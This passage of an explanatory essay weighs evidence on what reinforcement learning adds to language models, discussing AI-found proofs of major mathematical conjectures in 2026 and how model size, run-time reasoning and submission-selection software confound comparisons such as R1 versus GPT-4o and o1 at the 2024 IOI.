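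The clearest examples of results beyond anything people had achieved are in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is intractable. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof uses a completely new construction, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse*. In December an internal model at OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and one at Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces.

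These proofs cannot have been in any training data, so they are strong evidence that a model that begins by imitating people can go beyond what people have already worked out. They also fit the premise that checking can be much easier than demonstrating, because software such as Lean can verify a formal proof that no person knew how to write.

These results are much weaker evidence about how the models were able to find them. A proof checker can supply rewards in training, but it can also pick out a correct proof from thousands of attempts at run time. A model trained on the whole mathematical literature might also combine methods that no single mathematician knows all of, as Abreu and colleagues' models combined the knowledge of many experts. The two December results came from internal models, so people outside the companies can't repeat the work with a version trained without reinforcement.

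### What else changed at the same time

The same difficulty affects most comparisons between models of 2022 and models of 2026, because developers changed several things together, including model size. In DeepSeek's early trials, reinforcement did not produce meaningful gains on the AIME in models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, but worked well in much larger ones. Some of the apparent effect of reinforcement is therefore due to having a base model strong enough to benefit from it.

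Run-time computation increased too. On 366 competition problems from 2024, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o wrote 711 and solved 24.7%. Writing more was not enough by itself, since GPT-4o barely improved when Guo and colleagues let it vote over 16 attempts per problem, which took more tokens than R1 used. R1 could revise a line of reasoning, while GPT-4o could only start again, and R1-Zero had learned to revise through reinforcement. The effects of reinforcement and run-time computation are therefore hard to separate, even in principle.

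The software around a model can matter as much as its training. OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that allowed 50 submissions per problem. The model scored 213 points when a program chose which of its many candidate solutions to submit, and would have averaged 156 with random choices. With the same weights but 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold.

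Comparisons that start from one base model, such as R1-Zero against V3, remove some of these differences, but they cover tasks that take a person minutes or hours. To measure what outcome rewards add on month-long engineering tasks, a developer would have to train the same large model twice, once only on human work and once with reinforcement as well, and give both versions the same tools and computing budget.
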